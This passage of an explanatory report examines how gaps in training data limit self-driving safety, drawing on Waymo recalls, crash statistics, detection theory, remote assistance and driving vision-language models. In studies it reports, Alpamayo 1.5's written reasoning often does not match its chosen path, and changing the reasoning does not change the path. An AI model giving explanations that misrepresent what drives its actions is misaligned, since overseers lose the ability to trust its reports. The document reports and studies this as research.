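On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the filing, lists 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

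That is close to the 13 events over a similar period in spring, but the comparison is rough. Waymo had extended freeway service to Austin in September, and the two filings may count incidents differently. If the cars were driving many more freeway miles by autumn, the rate per mile could have fallen substantially. Determining whether the June update removed most of the failures or hardly any would require the freeway mileage for both periods.

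### An officer hidden from view

The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection on 8 May 2026, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report of what is probably the same crash, in Austin. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury.

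Here the car's software interpreted the signal correctly but stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A single photograph can't show this problem, because the right action depends on what happened a few seconds earlier. A developer would need recordings in which something hides an officer partway through an instruction, and these are much rarer than recordings of officers.

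Missing data is therefore a plausible cause, but adding data isn't the only possible remedy. Engineers could write a rule that an order to stop remains in force until an officer cancels it. The rule would need an exception for an officer who leaves without giving another signal. Claims Journal reports that Waymo finished its update on 6 November, but not whether the update changed the training data, a rule or both.

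### What the public record can't settle

A decision with the wrong priority may come from a programming error or from the training data. If a planning model learned its priorities by copying human drivers, it could have learned the wrong one because it had too few examples of a car waiting at a stop arm. If engineers set the priorities by hand, collecting more examples would not change them. Waymo's recall reports describe what the cars did and what the new software does differently, but not which parts of the software learned their behaviour from data.

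Waymo could separate these causes by replaying an incident in its simulator. Engineers would replace the perception system's output with a correct description of the scene, including the bus, its lights and the stop arm. If the simulated car still drove on, perception alone couldn't be the cause. They could then retrain the responsible model with more examples and test it on scenes kept out of training. An improvement would be evidence that the original training data had too few such examples. Outside researchers would learn more from a few published tests of this kind than from another count of incidents.

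A car that detects every child could still drive too fast past places where a child might be hidden, so detection isn't always the main question after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

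Incident counts depend on how closely the vehicles are observed. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, which made violations there easy to document. A district without such cameras could have had just as many violations and reported none. Repeated failures also attract more publicity than a single odd manoeuvre.

This makes the public record a poor sample for testing the heavy-tail ceiling. School-bus violations and closed-lane incidents look like repeated failures of known kinds, which better fixes could remove. But new kinds also keep appearing, and CBS News lists cars that shut down during a San Francisco power outage and others that disrupted traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Waymo could sort all its surprises by kind and calculate the share whose kind had occurred only once, which can't be done from news reports.

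### The fleet's crash record

A list of failures doesn't show how safe a fleet is overall. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The counts in this table are calculated from the differences and percentages in that comparison.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
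| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The figures include crashes that were other people's fault. There were only three serious crashes, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in that row should be at least about 85%.

Waymo's researchers made the calculation themselves. They took the company's crashes from reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human rates from police records in the same areas. They adjusted the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, they also allowed for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. That adjustment makes the reduction larger, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. They made no such adjustment for serious injuries, although police records may also omit some of those human crashes.

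Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. It also reports analysts' reservation that the data come only from urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. These outside checks are useful, but they depend largely on crashes that Waymo reports.

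Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections, a common type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 of these over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. This is a large safety gain, but it is little evidence of how safely Waymo's cars drive in rare situations.

The comparison also leaves out much of what went wrong in 2026. Its human crash rates exclude freeways, so it can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers there. The mileage comes from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so the data doesn't include San Antonio's flooded road. Passing a school bus or entering a closed lane doesn't add to the crash count if nobody gets hit. The crash record and the recalls can both be accurate because they cover different things.

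### How many miles a rare outcome takes to measure

Waymo's most severe crash category combines deaths with serious injuries. Deaths alone are much harder to compare, because human drivers in the United States cause only about one per 100 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how this low rate affects the testing of driverless cars.

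Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−λn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5%. That requires

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

At a human average of one death per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death just to show that it is probably no worse than that average. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall slightly short even if its cars had been involved in no fatal crashes. One death raises the requirement to about 474 million miles.

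Measuring the death rate precisely takes far longer. The typical chance error in a count of k events is √k, so its relative size is 1/√k. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a developer needs

1.96 / √k = 0.2, so k ≈ 96

At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 9.6 billion miles. Quartz reports that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months, or 4 million a week. At that pace, 9.6 billion miles would take about 46 years. A safer fleet would need even longer to reach the same precision, because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

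Serious injuries are easier to measure because they are more common. The human rate in Waymo's comparison is 0.21 per million miles, so 14 million miles without a serious injury would have been enough to pass the same test. Testing a single rare condition takes far more miles. If an unusual situation leads to one death in 10 billion miles, confirming that the cars do no worse would take 30 billion miles without a death of that kind.

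All of these totals hold only if the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. According to NHTSA, the fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The release that caused the school-bus fault came the following month, so those miles could not have revealed the fault. At 4 million miles a week, a release that stays in use for three months covers about 52 million miles. If a particular kind of failure never happens in that time, the developers can be 95% confident only that it occurs less often than about once in 17 million miles. A release could introduce a rarer failure, and Waymo could replace that release before anyone noticed the failure.

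## Limiting and noticing what the data did not cover

Besides fixing failures after they happen, developers can keep a system away from conditions missing from its training data, or build it to detect unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously.

### A smaller world

Whether a dataset is complete depends on the system's operational design domain, so a set of street images without snow is incomplete for a taxi service in Oslo but could be complete for one in Singapore.

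Narrowing the domain removes many conditions at once. In the earlier example, 20 factors with five values each gave 9.5 × 10^13 possible scenes. An operator can choose perhaps five of those factors, such as the town, road type, speed, weather and time of day. Fixing each at one value divides the number of scenes by 5^5, or 3,125, and leaves about 31 billion. The operator cannot control the other 15 factors, which include what pedestrians wear and carry. Someone can still crawl across the road on a dry afternoon in a mapped suburb, so the domain still has missing mass.

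Test results also depend on the domain. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that the certification company uses to check a system's supposed safe limits. Engineers start with a simplified model that predicts, for example, which combinations of speed and distance behind another car are safe. The real system may still fail for some of those combinations. A statistical model therefore learns from each test where failures are likely, and the engineers draw further tests from a mixture:

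q(x) = α × h(x) + (1 − α) × P(x)

P(x) is the probability of situation x in normal operation, and h(x) is concentrated on likely failures. As in the hostile-traffic tests, each failure is weighted by P(x)/q(x). Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α) × P(x), this weight can't exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 10 when α is 0.9. The mixture therefore keeps one unexpected failure from having an enormous weight. The result is an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

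DNV acknowledges that this limit holds only if P is right. Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of encounters in heavy rain and never otherwise. If 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, its overall failure rate is 0.001%, within the 0.003% that a 99.997% target allows. If the true share is 5%, the rate is 0.005% and the system misses the target.

### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to develop systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires datasets to be relevant and representative enough. Judged against the system's intended purpose, they must also be complete and contain no errors "to the best extent possible". Developers must take the setting of use into account, identify data gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. The article sets no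 numerical threshold. The Commission's 2021 draft required complete and error-free data without the words "to the best extent possible".

The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. A company that sells a medical image reader before that August 2028 date can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

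Article 10 won't apply directly to cars even then. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a malfunction could steer a car into a collision. But the Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own sectors' laws. Regulators have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write detailed rules under those laws.

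For cars, the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) gives more specific guidance on hazards that arise even though no part is defective, as when a working camera system misreads a scene. It divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by changing the system's design or restricting its use, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Nobody can list the scenarios that remain unknown, so developers have to provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. A Good-Turing estimate of how often new types of situation appear could be part of that evidence, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do.

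ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, treats a dataset much like any other engineered part, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Developers need evidence that the data suit the system's intended use, and a way to handle the shortcomings they find. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning, a dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain, and the developer's own data requirements specify what is sufficient.

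None of these documents requires an example of every possible condition, which is reasonable because nobody could prove that a dataset met such a requirement. But developers and whoever reviews their evidence must then decide much of what counts as enough data, and two companies could justify very different datasets for the same kind of car.

### Crossing the boundary

Fog can form halfway through a trip, even if the operational design domain excludes it. Suppose fog would affect 1% of encounters, and the operator avoids 95% of those by suspending service when fog is forecast. A fleet with a million encounters a day would still have about 500 in fog. If the camera system misses one person in ten in those conditions, it fails 50 times a day, but the 99.997% target allows only 30 failures from all causes. Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads and freeways have the same limitation.

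A car can easily monitor some boundaries of its domain by checking its position against a map and its speed against a limit. Other boundaries depend on perception. If the domain excludes roads where police are directing traffic, the car must recognise an officer directing traffic to detect that it has left the domain. A developer who excludes a condition from the training data may therefore still need examples of it, so that the car can detect when to stop.

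People often notice that something is wrong before they know what it is. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle. He slowed down because the scene seemed odd, then realised the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. Driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash. Every visible object was ordinary, so a driving system would have had to detect the dog's posture and treat it as a reason to slow down.

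### How a detector measures unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest kind uses the model's own confidence. A classifier calculates a number s_k for each class it knows, then converts these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ e^(s_j)

The sum covers all known classes. The largest p_k is the confidence, and the detector raises an alarm if the confidence is below a threshold such as 70%.

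Other detectors compare the network's internal representation of an image with those of the training images, and flag the image if even the closest match is far away. Developers can also train several models on the same data from different random starting points. The models should mostly agree on familiar images, so disagreement suggests that an image is unfamiliar.

A classifier's confidence can be high on unfamiliar inputs because its probabilities always add up to 100% across the known classes, with no share reserved for "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the classes' scores. Suppose a model distinguishes pedestrians from cyclists, and the difference between its two scores is proportional to some feature of the image. If a typical training image has a difference of 2, the model's confidence is 88%. A strange object with four times as much of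 the feature has a difference of 8, which gives a confidence of 99.97% even though no training example resembles it. Ordinary training raises confidence on correctly labelled examples but does not limit it on other inputs.

A system can flag an unfamiliar object by measuring how far its representation is from those of familiar objects, or by checking whether several models disagree about it. Both methods can fail. A network trained to separate pedestrians from cyclists may discard every detail that doesn't help with that task, so its representation of a strange object can end up close to those of familiar ones. Models trained on the same incomplete data can all make the same mistake and therefore agree.

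Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better tuning can't solve these problems. Confidence measures how sure a model is about which class an input belongs to, not whether the input is familiar. A model can be unsure about a half-hidden figure at dusk even if its training sample contains thousands of similar figures, and it may confidently misclassify something it has never encountered. The researchers find that larger models, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs don't remove this mismatch. Methods that estimate the data distribution directly also have fundamental limits.

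For a car, though, an alarm about a familiar but ambiguous figure can still be useful, because uncertainty about whether something is a person is a good reason to slow down. It is more dangerous for the model to misidentify an object with high confidence.

### Tests on roads

Researchers in automated driving usually test detectors on unusual objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five such tests. Three contain objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two contain small obstacles such as boxes and debris. One of its measures is the share of familiar pixels that the detector wrongly marks as unfamiliar when set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

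These tests are less demanding than they sound because of how the detector is trained. The training method cuts objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pastes them into Cityscapes street scenes as examples of unfamiliar objects. COCO includes horses, cows and elephants, so an animal in the test that is new to the perception model may already be familiar to the detector. The detector could therefore score well without being able to notice objects that appear in neither collection.

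False alarms are also a problem. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a lidar detector picking out armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in narrow alleys and on rural roads. But two older methods marked ordinary tree trunks as unfamiliar in a forest, and a car that stopped for every tree trunk would be useless there. These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate.

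When unfamiliar situations are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a fleet with a million encounters a day, it would catch 95 unfamiliar encounters, miss five and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar encounters.

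### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any method can be guaranteed to work. In their setting, a share π of the inputs in use comes from an unfamiliar distribution:

D = (1 − π) × D_in + π × D_out

The learner has examples only from D_in, the training distribution. Suppose a blurred image could come from either D_in or an unfamiliar distribution, and π is the share of inputs that come from the unfamiliar one. If π is very small, the image is probably familiar and the detector should accept it. If π is large, the detector should raise an alarm. The learner can't work out which response is better, because its training sample is the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that when the two distributions can overlap like this, no method is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error,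 however much training data it has.

They obtain a similar result with the AUC, a measure that doesn't depend on π. The AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half.

Ruling out overlap isn't enough either, because a finite sample leaves gaps between its examples. Each gap could contain familiar conditions that the sample happened to miss, or unfamiliar ones, and the data would look the same. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no detector can overcome this problem without further assumptions. The table lists some of the assumptions they studied, and its last column shows whether developers could calculate in advance how many examples they need.

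| Assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the probability density of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the familiar region has no holes or dents | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
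| The same, and familiar inputs are spread continuously | Yes | No |

In the fixed-distance case, every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, so the detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it rejects familiar inputs that have no training example within τ. The probability of meeting one of these is a version of the missing mass. Gaps in the data therefore cause false alarms instead of missed warnings, and more data reduces the false alarms.

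Rare driving conditions, such as a slippery dry road, can closely resemble familiar ones. An image of a construction worker holding a loose stop sign may differ from one of a pedestrian with a hand on a fixed sign by only a few pixels at the base of the pole. Such cases are much harder to detect as unfamiliar than an elephant on the road.

Fang and colleagues also identify cases where detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks, if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but the number of possible images from a one-megapixel colour camera has more than seven million digits. A more useful result covers a limited set of possible training distributions. Detection is then learnable if, for each distribution, a single rule can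 be nearly as good as possible on familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input at once. They conclude that detectors can work when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in content and style, but that developers shouldn't expect one method to work everywhere.

### Asking a person

A detector is useful only if there is a safe response to its alarm. A hospital can pass an unfamiliar scan to a radiologist, who usually has time to examine it. A car in moving traffic may have only seconds to respond. It can slow down or stop, but stopping can be dangerous, so driverless fleets also use remote assistants.

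Koopman considers these assistants essential to safety and lists four conditions for the arrangement to work.

1. **The car must know when to ask.** Learned models tend to be overconfident on edge cases, so the car may continue without requesting help.
2. **The assistant must understand the situation.** The live view may not be enough. If someone is lying on the road, for example, the assistant may need earlier footage to tell whether the car hit them or they tripped.
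3. **The assistant must have enough time and control.** Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer, and company policy may prevent the assistant from moving the car remotely.
4. **The assistant's mistakes must be rare enough.** If an assistant wrongly tells the car that a red light is green, the car can't be expected to discover the error before it moves. Companies therefore need to train, qualify and monitor their assistants.

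The second and fourth conditions are relevant to the school-bus incident. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant for help, but the assistant wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals, and the violation still occurred.

All of these conditions must hold for the car to get the right help. Suppose the car asks for help in 95% of unfamiliar encounters, the assistant understands 98% of those requests, has enough time and control in 95% of the cases they understand, and gives the right answer in 99% of the remaining cases. Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 88%. Of the 100 unfamiliar encounters a day in the earlier example, about 12 would go wrong at some step, although many of them might end harmlessly.

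Koopman claims that every driverless-car incident in the news comes from a failure of one of the four conditions. That is too broad, because any mistake a car makes without asking for help counts as a failure of the first condition. This includes cases where the car may have no time to ask, such as when a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle.

### When many cars call at once

The detector in the earlier example would raise about 10,000 alarms a day. If each led to a one-minute call, and the calls came independently at a steady average rate through the day, about seven assistants would be busy on average. A company with 20 on duty would rarely have a queue, since more than 20 calls would be open at once only about 1/70,000 of the time.

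A power cut breaks the assumption that cars need help independently of one another. If traffic lights fail across a city and 500 cars request help at once, the 20 assistants need 25 minutes to answer them all, even at a minute each. The waiting cars may block junctions, which makes the scenes harder to understand and the calls longer. After a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo said that a surge of requests from cars at dark traffic lights had delayed some responses. Koopman warns that companies should also plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one.

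Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and they would have little to do the rest of the time. A company could instead let one person decide for many cars, such as by telling the whole fleet to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. That would clear the queue quickly, but a wrong decision would affect every car that received it. The company could also suspend service before a forecast storm, though it would still need a plan for earthquakes and other emergencies that come without warning.

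## Arguments over whether the gap is permanent

People who call the gap permanent may mean that no finite dataset will ever contain every condition, that systems will always get some conditions wrong because those conditions are missing from their training data, or that the resulting risk will never be acceptable. These claims need different evidence, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

### From missing data to unacceptable risk

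Almost certainly, no finite dataset is complete. Something new can appear on an open road at any time, and ordinary things already combine in more ways than any fleet could record.

An incomplete dataset doesn't have to cause errors. The weather model GraphCast predicted more rain for Dubai than had fallen in any storm there in its training data. A simple rule can also cover an unlimited number of cases. If a car's lidar reliably measures the shape of whatever is on the road ahead, the rule "don't drive into anything solid" covers a wardrobe, a grand piano and objects not yet invented. The rule doesn't help with a police officer's hand signal, because knowing the shape of a hand isn't enough to know what the officer wants.

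The claim that some failures will always remain could mean that one particular condition, such as a person crawling across the road at night, will cause every future system to fail. A weaker and much more plausible reading is that at any given time the current system will get some condition wrong, even if developers eventually fix each one.

Whether the remaining failures make a system too dangerous depends on the risk per encounter, which weights each term of the average error by h(z), the average harm from an error in condition z:

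risk = Σ p(z) × r(z) × h(z)

The total risk can be small even if the list of failures never ends. Suppose one condition causes one injury in a billion encounters, another causes half as many, another half as many again, and so on forever. Together they cause two injuries in a billion encounters. The total would be larger if the rates fell more slowly. Waymo's fleet keeps having failures of known kinds, but it still has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

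A low overall failure rate may not be enough to make a self-driving system safe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcycle rider who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Because this scene is rare, a system that fails every time it occurs could still look safe on average, but they consider such a system unsafe because its failure is repeatable. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so any of them would make the same mistake. More data can reduce the risk, but people still have to decide which risks they will accept.

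### Koopman's forecast

Koopman thinks the industry probably won't solve the heavy-tail training problem "in the foreseeable future". In his view, catching enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations, but not enough. His forecast is an experienced engineer's judgement, not a calculation, and he also sells a book on the safety of such systems.

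Koopman argues that the industry has "already admitted defeat" because driverless fleets depend on remote assistants. That dependence is good evidence that today's software has gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps will last, since a company may find assistants cheaper than the next improvement. If the assistants make the whole service safe enough, the risk is acceptable even though the software still has gaps. Koopman sees nothing wrong with using assistants if companies do it safely. He expects the software's failures to last, but doesn't claim that the risk must stay unacceptable.

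### A world that keeps changing

Koopman also points out that the world is always changing, for example when new vehicles such as e-scooters appear, and that local customs matter too. The customs he lists include chairs that reserve parking spaces, families walking to worship on Friday evenings, Halloween, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. A fleet that moves to a new city will encounter customs that don't appear in its recordings. Some of these follow a calendar, though, so an operator could plan for them before any car fails.

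People may also adapt to the cars. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop for them, they may step into the road more often than they would in front of a human driver. Recordings from before the cars arrived would then understate how often this happens, and collecting more of them wouldn't help. Adaptation could also make driving easier, for instance if cyclists learn to predict what the cars will do. Researchers would need to observe the same streets before and after a fleet arrives to find out how people adapt.

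As a rough calculation, suppose 100 new kinds of condition appear each year, and the system fails on each kind until developers have 100 examples of it. Each kind then causes at most 100 failures, so the fleet averages at most 10,000 failures a year, or about 27 a day. That maximum would be nearly all of the 30 failures a day that the 99.997% target allows the example fleet.

The rarity of the new kinds doesn't affect this limit, because rarer kinds cause failures less often but for longer. The number of examples needed of each kind matters much more. If five were enough, the limit would be 500 failures a year, or between one and two a day, so the gap would be permanent but small. However, the figure of 100 new kinds is invented, and a fleet that keeps expanding into new cities could encounter many more.

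Researchers measure decay over time by training a model on images up to a certain date and testing it on later ones. *Drift Happens* (2026) does this with dated yearbook photographs and summarises the results as

F(ℓ) = average over i of M(i, i + ℓ)

Here M(i, j) is the accuracy in period j of a model whose training data ended in period i, and ℓ is the number of periods between i and j. Averaging over many cutoff dates helps separate the effect of time from the difficulty of a particular period.

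*Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) tested models on dated satellite images and found that a fine-tuned model (a pretrained model trained further on the task) stayed acceptable for about five years on average. It showed marked drift after about six years, as did most of the other models compared.

Five years is a long time between updates, but traffic may change faster than land seen from above. A model's average accuracy can also stay steady while the model fails on a new kind of vehicle from the day that vehicle appears. A carmaker would therefore need to test the model separately on new objects, however slowly its average accuracy declines.

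### Knowledge from outside the fleet

Pretraining on text, images and video from the web may teach a driving model about floods, parades and loose horses that no car in the fleet has recorded. Several recent driving models start from a vision-language model pretrained this way and write out their reasoning as they choose a path.

NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware to carmakers, describes one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The developers built it in four steps:

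1. They started with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model with extra training on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world.
2. They trained it to predict a car's path, using a collection of 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries.
3. They trained it further on video clips with written explanations that link something visible to a driving decision, such as yielding to a car that reached the intersection first.
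4. They used reinforcement learning to reward sound explanations, safe paths, and agreement between the explanation and the path.

On difficult recorded scenes, a small version of the model proposed six paths, and the best of them was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's path with training on explanations and 0.994 metres without it. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, training on explanations also cut the share in which the car left the road from 17% to 11%. The score that counts only close encounters that were the car's fault hardly changed, at 0.87 compared with 0.86. Both versions in each comparison had the same pretraining, so these results don't show how much the web knowledge contributed.

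In the reinforcement learning tests, rewarding only the quality of the written explanations raised that quality from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the explanations' agreement with the paths from 0.62 to 0.53. When the developers also rewarded agreement, it rose to 0.85.

Tests of a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, are less encouraging. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect, such as whether a car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The team included the chipmaker Renesas and an AI company, Fastcode AI. Alpamayo 1.5 got 36.9% right, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model with the same backbone, got 70.6%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may partly explain why Alpamayo 1.5 did worse than chance.

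Training for driving therefore seems to have removed or hidden some of what the general model could do. This isn't inevitable, because another driving model, OpenREAD, scored only 2.3 points below the general model it came from. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training rewards. Losses were largest when the rewards tied a model's reasoning to the paths in its driving data, and smallest when they graded answers separately.

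They also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning in one scene with text that recommended different behaviour, and the path didn't change. One scene shows only that this can happen, but across all 13 models in the study, answer accuracy had almost no correlation with path accuracy.

These questions came from ordinary street scenes in Boston and Singapore. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at NVIDIA, tested rarer situations by using an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path responded properly in 15.4% of cases, and its reasoning and path both did so in only 4.6%. In one scene, its reasoning included yielding to a cyclist, but its path steered without slowing down.

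A model that Foutter and colleagues trained to keep its reasoning and actions consistent reached 7.6% on the combined measure, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. The percentages match five scenes out of 66 and three out of 65, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The low scores may also be partly due to the artificial images, which none of the models had trained on. Gemini, a general-purpose Google model, added the hazards and judged the responses. Foutter and colleagues call the result a directional signal, not a measure of driving ability.

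A model can also predict an ordinary path without using much visual information. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that removed, blurred or scrambled the camera input to a driving model called Impromptu-VLA. Some changes made little difference to the model's behaviour, while others had a large effect on safety in simulation. The model also receives the car's recent motion, and it can often do well on recorded drives by continuing that motion.

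General models have a related weakness. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 interpreted driving scenes well but were much worse at predicting what would happen over the next 12 seconds. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Koopman writes that machine learning has "no common sense" and fakes it unevenly at best. The Alpamayo 1.5 results fit that description. But the gap between Alpamayo 1.5 and its general counterpart is much larger than the corresponding gap for OpenREAD, which suggests that part of the problem comes from how developers train these models, and they can change that.

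### The bitter lesson and the enumerable tail

AI researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods that can use more data and computation eventually outperform other methods. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that for driving, this means avoiding hand-designed components, starting with a general vision-language model, and continuing to add data and computation. They say much of the field now works this way.

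The lesson compares one method with another, so general learning could beat every hand-built system and still make too many mistakes to drive without supervision. Adding data may also stop helping much well before a system can drive unsupervised. In one test of the smallest Alpamayo model, going from 100,000 to 500,000 video clips cut the path error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but going to 2 million cut it only to 0.874. NVIDIA kept the number of training steps fixed, so a longer run or a larger model might have gained more from the extra clips.

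Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't reject the lesson, but they want to direct the scaling with Meteor, Mobileye's own search tool, because they believe the long tail is "enumerable", though huge.

In mathematics, an enumerable list can be endless, like the list of whole numbers, and even a finite list can be too long to check. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10^30 possible ten-word descriptions. Most would be nonsense, but nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them. Mobileye's claim is therefore useful only if the search finds the most dangerous scenarios early.

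Mobileye's examples include passengers spilling out of a bus, loose rubbish, and an aeroplane on the road. They show that the search finds real rare scenes, but not how much risk is still missing from the list. Mobileye could test this by measuring, in a fresh random sample of failures, how much of the harm came from scenarios it had not yet named. If that share fell over time, it would support the claim much better than more examples would.

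### Tesla's ten billion miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Electrek reports that his earlier figure was 6 billion, and that Tesla had missed its promise to deliver unsupervised driving by the end of 2025.

Tesla passed the new mark in May, when its cars had driven 10.03 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software switched on. Carscoops reports that they were adding about 29 million miles a day. At that rate, the total would have passed 15 billion by December.

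Human drivers supervised nearly all of those miles. Tesla's robotaxis had covered one million miles without supervision by early September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*, and nearly two million by the end of that month. Tesla's head of AI said customers' cars might drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that this would apply only where the company's robotaxis already operate. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

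Musk's own forecast was much bolder. In *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Musk was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Minutes later, Musk was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel. Ehsan links such promises to the company's $1.68 trillion valuation, which gives Musk a strong reason to sound confident. For comparison, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* notes that Waymo served 11 US metropolitan areas in May 2026, in a world with over 12,000 cities.

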